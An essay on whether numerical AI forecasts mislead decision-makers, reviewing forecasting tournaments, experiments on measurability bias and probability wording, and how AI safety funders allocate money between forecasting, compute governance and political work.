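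In the 2022 tournament, differing expectations about benchmark progress weren't an important source of disagreement about AI's impact. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the founders of the AI company Mechanize, whose forecast dates differ partly because they disagree about how well benchmark scores indicate whether AI can replace human workers. The number they disagree about is easy to identify, but no benchmark result will settle their dispute. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, however, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores.

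In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study of AI's economic effects, economists, AI experts and others forecast growth and employment under different assumptions about how fast AI would improve. These conditional forecasts separated disagreement about how capable AI would become from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and the second was larger. This result is useful because it focuses the argument on the bottlenecks and substitution between inputs that growth economists study. However, the institute has had trouble finding experts who expect AI to transform the economy as quickly as the leaders of AI companies do, so its panels may under-represent that side of the public debate.

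The argument about the November 2026 forecasts shows how splitting a forecast into explicit steps can help. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli separated this into two steps, in which AI first automates AI research and the automated researchers then produce AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. METR's report is evidence about the first step. But many people with longer timelines doubt the second, because they think AI will need data from other fields that automated research can't supply, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that, however fast Anthropic is moving. Writing down a probability for each step makes this easy to see, though the same distinction can be made in words.

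### Whether numbers bring people closer together

The participants in the 2022 tournament had months of discussion and rewards for helpful explanations, yet few changed their minds. The collaboration between concerned people and sceptics was more intensive but had a similar result. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. With only 11 people in each group, one or two changed answers could account for this, and the institute didn't consider it a substantial move by either side. These studies show that numbers aren't enough to produce agreement. They can't show whether people would have agreed even less without numbers, because neither study had a comparison group that discussed the same questions without them.

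Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI were 21 years apart in 2022 and three years apart by April 2025, when they had been working together for over a year. Part of this convergence came from explicit modelling. Lifland moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024 after early versions of the timeline model gave shorter dates than he expected. But he thinks he had moved from 2038 to 2035 earlier that year at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with short timelines. Colleagues' forecasts can converge in this way without anyone learning anything about AI, and a reader who sees only the published medians can't tell whether that happened.

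People seem to agree more easily on narrower subjects. The institute says experts and superforecasters have so far given fairly similar answers about how much AI raises the risk of biological attacks and which safeguards would help. These questions concern the next few years and specific policies, so they depend less on people's general views about the future.

New evidence has also changed minds, though unevenly. After METR's report, every forecaster on Lifland's team expected automated AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of automated AI researchers arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but became less convinced as he worked through the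 figures.

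## Experiments on how numbers sway decisions

The critics' third premise is that funders have a measurability bias, meaning they give more weight to considerations that come with numbers. This premise needs its own evidence, because people can give an accurate figure too much weight or ignore a spurious one. Researchers can test for the bias by varying which facts they present as numbers and keeping everything else the same.

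### Choices with one attribute in numbers

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, looked for this bias in 21 experiments with about 23,000 people and registered their predictions in advance. Participants usually chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to give as a number and presented the other in words, icons or bars. The effect appeared in 20 of the experiments, and the remaining one tested a possible explanation for it.

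In the simplest experiment, Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Some participants read the ratings as numbers and saw the prices as rows of dollar signs, and 51.6% of them chose Luxe. Others read the prices as numbers and saw the ratings as rows of stars, and only 33.0% of them chose Luxe. The same thing happened with other choices:

| Option | Share choosing it when its stronger attribute is a number | Share choosing it when its weaker attribute is a number |
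|---|---|---|
| Dearer hotel with a better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better transport links | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker with the higher maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with better finances (701 people, in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity with better finances (602 people, representative of the US) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

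Because people were randomly assigned to a format, each gap between the groups is the minimum share of people whose choice depended on the format. For the hotels, that minimum is about 19%.

The last three rows involve real money. In the charity experiments, each participant sent a $1 donation to one of two environmental charities. The Natural Resources Defense Council scored higher on accountability and finance (96% against 85%), and The Nature Conservancy scored higher on culture and community (93% against 88%). The format changed at least 15% of the choices in one experiment and 30% in the other. Chang and colleagues also advertised a vote on Facebook and Instagram, with $1,000 for the winning charity. The gap was 13 percentage points, but only 236 people voted, too few to rule out chance.

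In the hiring experiment, participants earned money according to how well their chosen worker had done in a trivia game. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better than scores in a game about angles did. People who saw the angles score as a number relied on it too much and earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number.

These gaps alone don't show which format distorts people's choices, but an experiment that included same-format groups shows that mixing the formats does. Participants chose which of two employees to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. When both likelihoods were given in numbers, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance. When both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could be chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood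 of staying was.

This leaves critics of AI forecasts with a dilemma. A funder could restore the balance between compute and institutions by putting numbers on both, but many of the numbers for institutions would be falsely precise. It could instead describe both in words, but it would lose some good measurements of compute.

Giving a range instead of a single figure, a common remedy for false precision, doesn't help with measurability bias. The numerical grades in the intern experiment were already ranges, such as 93–97%. The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe a choice of restaurants in which the bias persisted whether the price was $35 or "$25 to $45". A forecaster who gives a wide, honest range of dates for AGI could still draw attention away from considerations that have no figures.

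### Why numbers get more weight

Chang and colleagues think that numbers get more weight because they are easier to compare. It takes a little more thought to judge how far "excellent" is from "moderate" than how far 5 is from 3. To test this explanation, they asked people to choose between two plans for a city park, one with greater benefits to the community and the other more efficient. Some people saw simple scores, 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw the same values written as 51/68 and 23/92, which are hard to compare.

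With the simple scores, 84.1% of people chose the more beneficial park when its benefits were given in numbers, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was given in numbers. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%. Chang and colleagues describe the bias as weaker with the fractions, but by these figures it reversed, and people gave less weight to whichever attribute was in numbers. A second, similar experiment also found that awkward numbers reduced the bias.

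The researchers also tested other explanations. People didn't take a number as a sign that an attribute was important. About three-quarters of those choosing a restaurant said cost mattered more than travel time, whichever of the two was shown in numbers. Most people also correctly judged that the differences shown in numbers and in bars were the same size. Making people wait ten seconds before choosing didn't remove the bias.

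People who felt comfortable with numbers were more affected. In the representative American sample, the average effect was 30 percentage points, and it grew by about 10 percentage points with each extra point on a six-point scale of self-rated comfort. Actual skill with numbers, measured by a short test, made no detectable difference.

### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Critics of false precision also worry that stating a probability as a number makes a guess look scientific and encourages rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers around the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

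In one experiment, participants read about a possible hostage rescue, a drone strike, or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each scenario had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. Participants were randomly assigned to read the probabilities as phrases or as percentages. They then rated their support for going ahead, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

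Percentages had the clearest effect in the neutral version of the hostage rescue story, where they lowered support for the mission by 0.92 points among the 208 officials in the main sample and by 0.98 among the online participants. In a second sample of 199 officials, who read only this version, average support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Across all the stories, support fell by 0.45 points among the online participants but by only 0.10 in the main sample of officials, which could easily be chance. Percentages didn't detectably increase support in any version of any story.

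Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers don't create an illusion of rigour that pushes people into action. They leave open whether the extra caution came from more careful thought or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. Percentages make some reasoning easier. In the hostage story, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and, if so, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplying these gives only a 52% chance of success, which is hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely".

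The choice of percentages is another, more mundane explanation. They came from an official scale that divides 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, and people don't usually use the phrases that way. The last column of this table gives typical readings of the phrases, from an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite.

| Event | Phrase | Percentage shown | Typical reading of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
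| Hostages are in the building | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| Rescue succeeds if they are | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| Soldiers are killed or wounded | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are killed or wounded | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

If the officials read the phrases in the usual way, those who saw percentages were considering a more dangerous mission, so some of their caution may have come from the worse odds.

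Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They gave 200 British people lottery tickets that paid either £2 or nothing, and asked for the lowest price they would accept for them. When the chance of winning was about half or more, people who saw it as a phrase, such as "likely", asked for less than people who saw it as a percentage, such as 75%. This was true even of people who translated the phrases correctly. The researchers attribute the difference to the dislike of unknown odds seen in Ellsberg's urn problem.

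The lottery result is closer to what critics fear, because people found a gamble more attractive when it came with a number. But the percentages in the lottery were accurate, and no one could lose money on the tickets. The hostage story gave percentages for the dangers as well as the chance of success. Numbers may therefore encourage or discourage action depending on what they describe. Neither experiment tested whether people can tell a well-founded probability from a guess.

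Friedman and colleagues also studied people who produced the probabilities themselves. Participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, mostly checkable facts, using either percentages or the seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. They were too confident, with answers that averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the officials who used phrases. The gap in accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers scored the phrases by their typical meanings.

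The least accurate officials accounted for most of the gap. Without the worst quarter, the gap was 5%, and among the better half it was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the study of rounded forecasts, in which the most skilled forecasters benefited most from precision. It also suggests that a funder should be more careful about asking for percentages from untrained staff than from people with good records.

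The wording of a question can also inflate the answers. In an experiment in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. If AI forecasters have the same tendency, a survey that asks only for the chance of catastrophe will get a higher figure than one that asks half its participants for the chance of avoiding it.

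### Policymakers and managers

People who decide which programmes to fund are more like grantmakers than hotel guests are. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that such people make too little use of some numbers. The participants were 192 federal employees from 22 American agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. They read about imaginary programmes, including how many people each would reach and how long its effects would last, and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one.

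A 1% increase in a programme's impact raised the employees' valuation by only about 0.33%. At that rate, they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. Some of this insensitivity may reflect reasonable preferences, since an agency may value starting a programme whatever its size. But two simple aids made the valuations much more sensitive to impact. A calculator that turned the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised the 0.33% to 0.53%, although it added no information. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised it to 0.59%.

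The employees underused figures that were hard to combine and responded more once somebody had done the arithmetic, which supports the idea that ease of comparison matters. The calculator would presumably help a funder choose between two programmes that differ only in measurable ways. It would leave out any benefit that has no figure to enter, so it might also make measurability bias worse.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, tested more directly whether political considerations still influence decisions when evidence of impact is available. They showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of imaginary programmes with up to 15 randomly varied features. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable political conditions raised the likelihood of a recommendation by 8.9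 points compared with unfavourable ones, and low cost raised it by 5.7 points compared with high cost.

Politics therefore still mattered, but less than impact. The 28 points don't measure how much numbers sway people, because people should prefer a programme that works to one that doesn't, and some participants read about the effects in words. But large effects were over 10 points more persuasive when stated as percentage changes than as percentage-point changes. A rise in employment from 10% to 15%, for example, sounds better as "50% higher" than as "5 points higher". Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues invited took part, so the participants may not be typical.

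The employees paid little attention to the quality of the evidence. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme supported by a randomised trial than one supported by focus group reports, a difference that could be due to chance. They even rated a study as more rigorous when it reported a large effect. These results suggest that readers may not discount weakly supported numbers. Spohn and colleagues also reviewed nearly 16,000 research documents and found that they seldom discussed political context, so officials often have no information about it to weigh.

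Business students were more sceptical. *Quantification and Persuasion in Managerial Judgement* (Kadous, Koonce and Towry, 2005) found that a good numerical analysis makes a proposal's author look more competent and a good outcome more plausible, but can also attract criticism of the details. In the experiments, described in Knowledge@Wharton's *It's All in the Numbers. Or Is It?* (2003), MBA students with work experience considered a manager's proposal to postpone expensive maintenance. Numbers made the proposal more persuasive only if they seemed objective and the manager had no reason to mislead the company. Towry warned that numbers without good facts behind them could be worse than no numbers.

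These students knew who had prepared the figures and what he stood to gain, whereas the local government employees saw tables that named no author. That may explain why only the students were suspicious. A funder reading a probability of AI catastrophe is closer to the students' position, because the funder usually knows who produced the number and can ask how.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

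Institutions may also use numbers to protect themselves. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis much more formal in the mid-twentieth century, as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans for dams. Victorian actuaries in Britain had enough standing to resist when members of Parliament wanted fixed rules for judging insurance companies, and they replied that the work required an expert's discretion.

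By Porter's account, a foundation that answers to one or two donors needs numbers less than a government agency does, but it may still want them to convince critics, staff and other donors. Open Philanthropy's public case for forecasting fits this pattern, since it mentioned transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. Numbers that a funder adopts to convince others may have little influence on its choices, though their influence could grow if staff start to favour grants they can easily defend.

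### How far this applies to grantmakers

None of these experiments studied professional grantmakers, who may spend months on a decision, argue about it with colleagues and question the applicants. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants finished in two or three minutes, and we can infer almost nothing about the effect of months of deliberation from a compulsory ten-second wait. Grantmakers have time to notice that a proposal leaves out politics, or that a forecast is a guess.

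Discussion with colleagues is a less certain safeguard. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites evidence that groups with diverse views can reduce their members' biases, but that like-minded groups can worsen them. Funders who commission forecasts are also likely to feel comfortable with numbers, and people who felt that way were the most affected in the American charity experiment.

Grantmakers often judge proposals one at a time, but numbers may still sway them. When Chang and colleagues showed people only Hotel Luxe, 72.4% would book it if its rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2% if its price was given as a number. For Hotel Milton, the format made no detectable difference.

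The experiments also differ from grantmaking in what participants knew. Chang and colleagues tried to give the same information in both formats, so any change in people's choices was a bias. In real life, a factor often lacks a number because people know less about it. A funder who gives more money to work on compute than to work on institutions might be favouring what it can count, or might reasonably prefer projects whose results it can predict. We can't tell which from its spending alone. A better test would be to give grantmakers the same two proposals and choose at random which strengths to express in numbers.

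## Whether AI safety funders favour what can be measured

Without an experiment on grantmakers, the claim that AI safety funders favour measurable work has to rest on their grants and the reasons they give for them. Many of these funders draw on effective altruism, whose members usually rank problems by importance, tractability (how much difference more money could make) and neglectedness (how little other people are doing about them). Much of their money could go to measurable work because it scores well on these criteria, so evidence of a bias would have to show a preference for measurable topics that remains after accounting for all three.

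### What would count as proof

To test whether funders favour measurable topics, a researcher would need to know how much money went to compute, institutions, politics and other topics. Someone other than the funder would also have to judge how important and tractable each topic is. This judgement is difficult because being measurable can make a topic more tractable. A regulator can enforce a limit on something it can count, so a funder may sensibly prefer work on that limit to work on a vaguer goal of equal importance.

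A funder with no bias also has reason to distrust vague estimates. Suppose the true value of proposals averages 2 units of good per dollar, with a variance of 4. The funder's estimates have an error variance of 1 for measurable proposals and 16 for vague ones. If values and errors follow normal distributions, the best guess at a proposal's true value is

2 + (estimate − 2) × 4 / (4 + error variance).

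| Funder's estimate | Best guess if the proposal is measurable | Best guess if it is vague |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

This funder marks down vague proposals that look excellent and marks up vague ones that look useless, whereas a biased funder would mark down both. To tell the two funders apart, a researcher would need to see rejected applications as well as published grants, because proposals that look useless never get funded.

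### Money for forecasting and tracking AI

The most direct evidence for the claim is the money funders have spent on measuring AI and predicting its progress. Open Philanthropy paid for planning work by Philip Tetlock in October 2021. Its next two grants, described in its *Forecasting Research Institute*, were for testing forecasting techniques and building a new platform. It announced further general support in February 2025, and also paid for a benchmark of how well language models forecast. It has supported Epoch AI's research on trends in machine learning since 2022, and its 2025 grant to Epoch AI was partly to help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. A comment on Tereick's announcement of the forecasting programme lists other large grants to Metaculus and a University of Maryland laboratory.

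| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, including Tetlock's planning work | $275,000; $6,305,675; $10,080,000; $100,000 | $16.8 million |
| Epoch AI | $1,960,000; $188,558; $6,922,565; $4,132,488 | $13.2 million |
| Metaculus | $5,500,000; $3,000,000 | $8.5 million |
| University of Maryland laboratory | $7,993,780 | $8.0 million |

These grants total about $46.5 million, and the list is probably incomplete. That is a large sum for a small research field, but little more than 1% of the $4 billion that the funder's founding donors had given across all causes. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, made jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell, provided $276 million for malaria nets, about six times the total of these grants.

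The more useful comparison would be with the funder's spending on AI institutions and politics. Without a reliable breakdown of AI grants by topic, nobody can say whether $46.5 million for measurement is out of proportion. Such a breakdown would also be hard to make. The Maryland laboratory, for example, was to build two forecasting platforms to answer policymakers' questions, so its grant could count as spending on measurement or on better government.

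Forecasting is prominent in the field's culture. Researchers who studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads ideas identified four central practices: building an online community, forecasting AI, doing safety research and running prize competitions. They say these practices help hold the community together and carry its ideas into companies, universities and governments. But forecasting's prominence doesn't show that it receives too much money, and a community worried about a future danger has an obvious reason to forecast.

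People may also fund forecasting because they enjoy it. In the most popular early comment on Tereick's announcement, a reader suggested that effective altruism attracts curious people with scientific training who like games, and asked for a robust case that forecasting was a good use of charitable funding. Another complained that competitions built for forecasters' enjoyment had little connection to what decision-makers needed. Oliver Habryka replied that the community's interest in forecasting was much older than the game-like platforms. If enjoyment explains the funding, the funders are biased, but not in a way that would lead them to favour compute over institutions.

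In the same discussion, Eli Lifland said he thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants did much less good in expectation than its AI safety grants. He excluded Epoch AI because he regarded its work as AI research. He also found the forecasting platforms' visible influence underwhelming for their cost, but said they might have private influence. He suspected that effective altruists overrate forecasting as a cause and that everyone else underrates it.

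More recent decisions have gone against forecasting. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026, after applications had closed, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. It gave no reason for closing the fund, and its key forecasting grants continue elsewhere, so the closure is weak evidence about its preferences. Some observers welcomed the closure because forecasting proposals would now have to compete with other kinds of AI work.

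QURI, a small organisation that builds tools for making numerical estimates, is moving into maintenance mode. Discussing the decision, a representative said that raising money had been hard because most funders in effective altruism now focused on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks, and that the Future Fund and Coefficient Giving had each been interested in this kind of work only briefly. Funders who generally favoured quantitative work might have been expected to support such a group, though they could have had other reasons not to.

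### Two contests about probabilities

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invited the public to persuade it to change its views about AI. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of the fund's stated probabilities to a set threshold, and up to $1.5 million for larger changes.

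| Claim | The fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

These were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he said they were not based on a detailed, well-tested model. He wanted to find any mistakes quickly because they would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He also arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries, since people who had already spent tens of millions on AI risk might be reluctant to admit an error.

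In announcing the contest, the fund acknowledged that it might be right about AI in general but should be "focusing on entirely different aspects of the problem". One reader pointed out that the contest offered no prize for showing this. It also offered none for showing that another cause mattered more. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly", and might try others if the experiment went well.

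This is about the clearest example of measurability bias in the record, because the funder chose its questions partly for how easy the answers were to judge. The same reader's comments suggest what the funder could have missed as a result. Suppose $1 billion would remove all the risk from AI, and each $1 million removes an equal share. If the risk is 15%, $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points. The reduction is a tenth as large if the true risk is only 1.5%, or if the risk is 15% but removing it costs $10 billion. The reader thought it would be much easier to change the fund's mind about the cost than about the risk, yet the prizes covered only the risk.

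A reader who worked in the field objected that people needed more solutions no matter when AGI arrived, and that the contest wouldn't produce any. But the fund could have looked for solutions through its ordinary grants, so the contest alone doesn't show that it neglected them. The fund probably never paid the prizes. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead thought payment was very unlikely.

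Open Philanthropy adopted the idea with much less money. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) announced $225,000 in prizes for essays on two questions, again the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. The judges' own answers to the first ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Those are the Future Fund's two prize thresholds, so the judges' disagreement already covered the whole range between them.

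The contest attracted 135 entries, and *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft) lists six winners. One inferred from financial markets that investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another argued from reference classes. Others made conceptual arguments, for example that human evolution is no evidence about whether AI will suddenly slip out of control. The judges rewarded clear reasoning even where they rejected the conclusion. Asking for a probability therefore didn't limit the answers to arithmetic, though it did limit their subject. None of the winning titles mentions governments, companies or voters.

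Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The results included low estimates of AI risk from superforecasters, and Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. So numbers don't always confirm what a funder already believes, though a funder can praise a challenge without changing how it spends its money.

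### Compute as something to count and to control

Critics usually cite compute as an example of a topic that attracts attention because people can measure it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for governing AI through compute, which they described as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find large data centres, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and anyone with the records can add up the operations used in training. Data and algorithms are much harder to find, withhold or count.

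Lawmakers have written thresholds for training computation into AI laws. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on the most advanced AI, signed in September 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and placed the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

A fixed number of operations is precise, but it is only a stand-in for what an AI model can do, and it becomes a worse one as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, developers will need only a tenth as many operations for the same ability after 2.1 years. A new AI model as capable as one that just crosses California's threshold today would then fall far below it. Published estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so this tenfold reduction could take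 from 5.7 years to one year. The European law partly allows for this by letting officials change the threshold and designate AI models on other grounds, such as their number of users. Legislators wanted a simple count because those other grounds require more judgement.

None of this shows that philanthropists fund compute work because chips can be counted. They might fund it because a government that wants to slow or inspect AI development has few better places to apply pressure. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the finest circuits. That reason would hold even if funders could count chips only roughly.

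Evidence on how funders treat topics that are controllable but hard to measure would help separate the two explanations. For example, a company's board can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a dangerous product, but nobody has a good measure of a board's independence. If funders neglected boards in favour of things that were just as controllable and important but could be counted, the critics would have a strong case.

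Compute and institutions also overlap more than critics suggest. California's law uses a compute count to decide which developers must publish safety plans, and it also covers serious incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A grant to design the compute threshold funds compute governance, but its purpose is to make institutions work.

Funders also pay directly for work on institutions. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance, copied on Longterm Wiki, sought work on policy, oversight and institutional responses, and closed in January 2026. EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, is starting a Transformative AI Fund that focuses on technical safety and governance and lists forecasting among its supporting fields. These programmes show that funders don't ignore institutions, but not whether work on institutions gets enough money. A call for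 governance proposals may also end up funding measurable projects.

### How AI safety became a cause

Effective altruists became known for comparing charities by lives saved per dollar, so their move into AI is a good test of how strongly they prefer measurable work. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares AI safety with two of the movement's other causes, tropical diseases and meat grown from animal cells. It draws on interviews and documents, and uses the term "metric work" for building rankings, categories and measures of a charity's effect.

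For tropical diseases, the movement favoured treatments with a known cost and effect. Taillandier and colleagues observe that it typically preferred to give people deworming pills rather than build up public health systems. Critics who say funders favour what can be measured would expect this, although pills may have been the better use of money. The figures were also fragile. In 2012, the pledge organisation Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming after reviewers found significant errors in the data behind it.

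The movement entered AI safety with much less evidence of this kind. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few people qualified to judge its work had endorsed it. Open Philanthropy changed its mind about AI in 2015 after what it called a shallow investigation, which was mostly informal conversations. By then Karnofsky believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and his colleagues thought that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably predict breakthroughs. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that funders relied on intuition and justified AI safety mainly by its potentially huge reward, not by strong evidence that money would help.

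A funder that insisted on measurable results would have kept funding malaria programmes. But numerical estimates also helped people make a successful case for AI safety. One researcher told Taillandier and colleagues that global health had offered "roughly crisp measures" of the cost of saving a life, until people began adding astronomical numbers of future lives to the calculation. Malaria and deworming programmes then looked less valuable. Another interviewee called the expected values from such calculations "magic numbers".

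People can therefore give AI risk a number without measuring anything. The hotel and charity experiments suggest such a number may be enough to influence a choice. If funders have a similar bias, it would favour any topic with a probability attached, however weak the evidence. Measurable topics would benefit only because figures for them are easier to find.

Several interviewees doubted their own metrics, and one admitted that effective altruists had grown tired of rigorous, expensive trials that found almost no effect. Numbers were also only one consideration among several. Animal Charity Evaluators, for example, decided that its estimate of one cell-grown meat group's cost-effectiveness was too speculative, but still thought the group's work could have a large impact.

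### How funders judge political work

In 2025, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, published a long criticism of the main AI safety funders. His complaint was nearly the opposite of a bias towards what can be measured. He found that funders judged grants informally, without a written scale that gave points for particular achievements. His rejection letters from Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy contained no scores, benchmarks or figures. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but it applied them "holistically".

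Another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, did score applications. Its staff gave each one between −5 and +5 and compared the average with a threshold, then 2.9. But no written rules connected the score to anything an applicant had done. A fund manager told the lobbyist that he knew of no functioning fund with formal criteria. A different grantmaker was wary of explicit targets because he feared that applicants would chase them, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff.

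The lobbyist did think that funders were biased toward research and away from political advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and attributed this to the grantmakers' backgrounds. At five funders, he counted one grantmaker with definite political expertise, five borderline cases and ten with slight political experience. He gave the borderline cases half weight and the slight ones 15%, for a total equivalent to five political experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or almost four for each political expert.

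That ratio is itself falsely precise, since it falls to 2.2 if all five borderline cases count as political experts and rises to 8.6 if they all count as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, so his general point holds. The link to funding is less secure, because he was writing about funders that had turned his group down and he inferred their motives from their careers.

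Open Philanthropy gave other reasons in its letter. It doubted the group's political skill, and it set an especially high bar for organisations of this legal type because their donors get less favourable tax treatment. American tax law could therefore explain low spending on lobbying without any bias. It wouldn't explain a reluctance to fund political education or research on institutions, which ordinary charities can do.

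Parts of his argument do support the claim that funders favour what can be measured. Funders of a malaria programme can count cases and learn which grants worked, whereas funders of a group that slightly lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe may see no change at all. Funders therefore get little feedback about advocacy, and he thought they fell back on what felt familiar. When a reader objected that people can assess an advocacy campaign in some detail, he agreed but said it took deliberate effort. He suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press mentions, and edits to bills, with the edits weighted by importance.

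But research is no easier to judge. He pointed out that a funder can count a paper's citations without knowing who will act differently because of it, or how that would make AI safer. He said advocacy offers at least as many things to count. If he is right, funders' preference for research is poor evidence that they prefer measurable results, unless they find citation counts more convincing than counts of meetings.

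He proposed more measurement, with written goals, points for each, and an explanation whenever a grantmaker overruled the total. This might correct an unconscious preference for researchers. It might also introduce the bias the critics fear, since applicants and grantmakers would focus more on whatever earned points. He expected a sufficiently detailed list to prevent most of this, and compared it to a food inspector's checklist. However, a clean kitchen is much more closely tied to food safety than a meeting with a senator is to preventing a catastrophe.

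### The 2026 dispute over forecasting grants

In April 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster called on effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. He estimated they had spent nearly $100 million on it, about twice the total of the grants listed above, which cover one funder and four recipients. He accepted that gambling on a few grants with a small chance of a huge benefit had been reasonable, but he thought funders who gamble must stop when no benefit appears.

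He could point to results from other causes, such as hens freed from cages, malaria deaths prevented and laws passed, but he could find no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. In his view, forecasting survived because it had become part of the community's culture and let people enjoy a game while feeling useful.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence was confidential. He said that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies, that it had advised senior American national security officials, and that funders had seen private case studies. The one case he could describe publicly was that the 2022 tournament had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Forecasters in the tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks,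 and the results had shown that progress on them wouldn't settle the main disagreements about AI's impact.

In that case, one measurement project led to another. Critics of the preference for measurable work worry about this kind of cycle because nobody in it has to ask whether the money would do more good in politics. Yet the tournament's finding was partly a warning that existing measurements missed what mattered, and Open Philanthropy responded by looking for more relevant ones.

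The chief executive also argued that the fair comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data for general use, whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to trace. Governments and philanthropists were spending billions on AI policy, so he thought it reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. He conceded that the impact so far was well short of what he had hoped.

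Several readers weren't satisfied with the reply. The critic warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. Another commenter thought that little of the reply would remain without its AI examples, and that forecasting should therefore compete with other AI safety work for money. The chief executive broadly agreed. Someone else questioned whether influencing company policies was a benefit, since superforecasters had given a very low probability of extinction from AI, which might have made companies less cautious. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and subject experts had so far roughly agreed.

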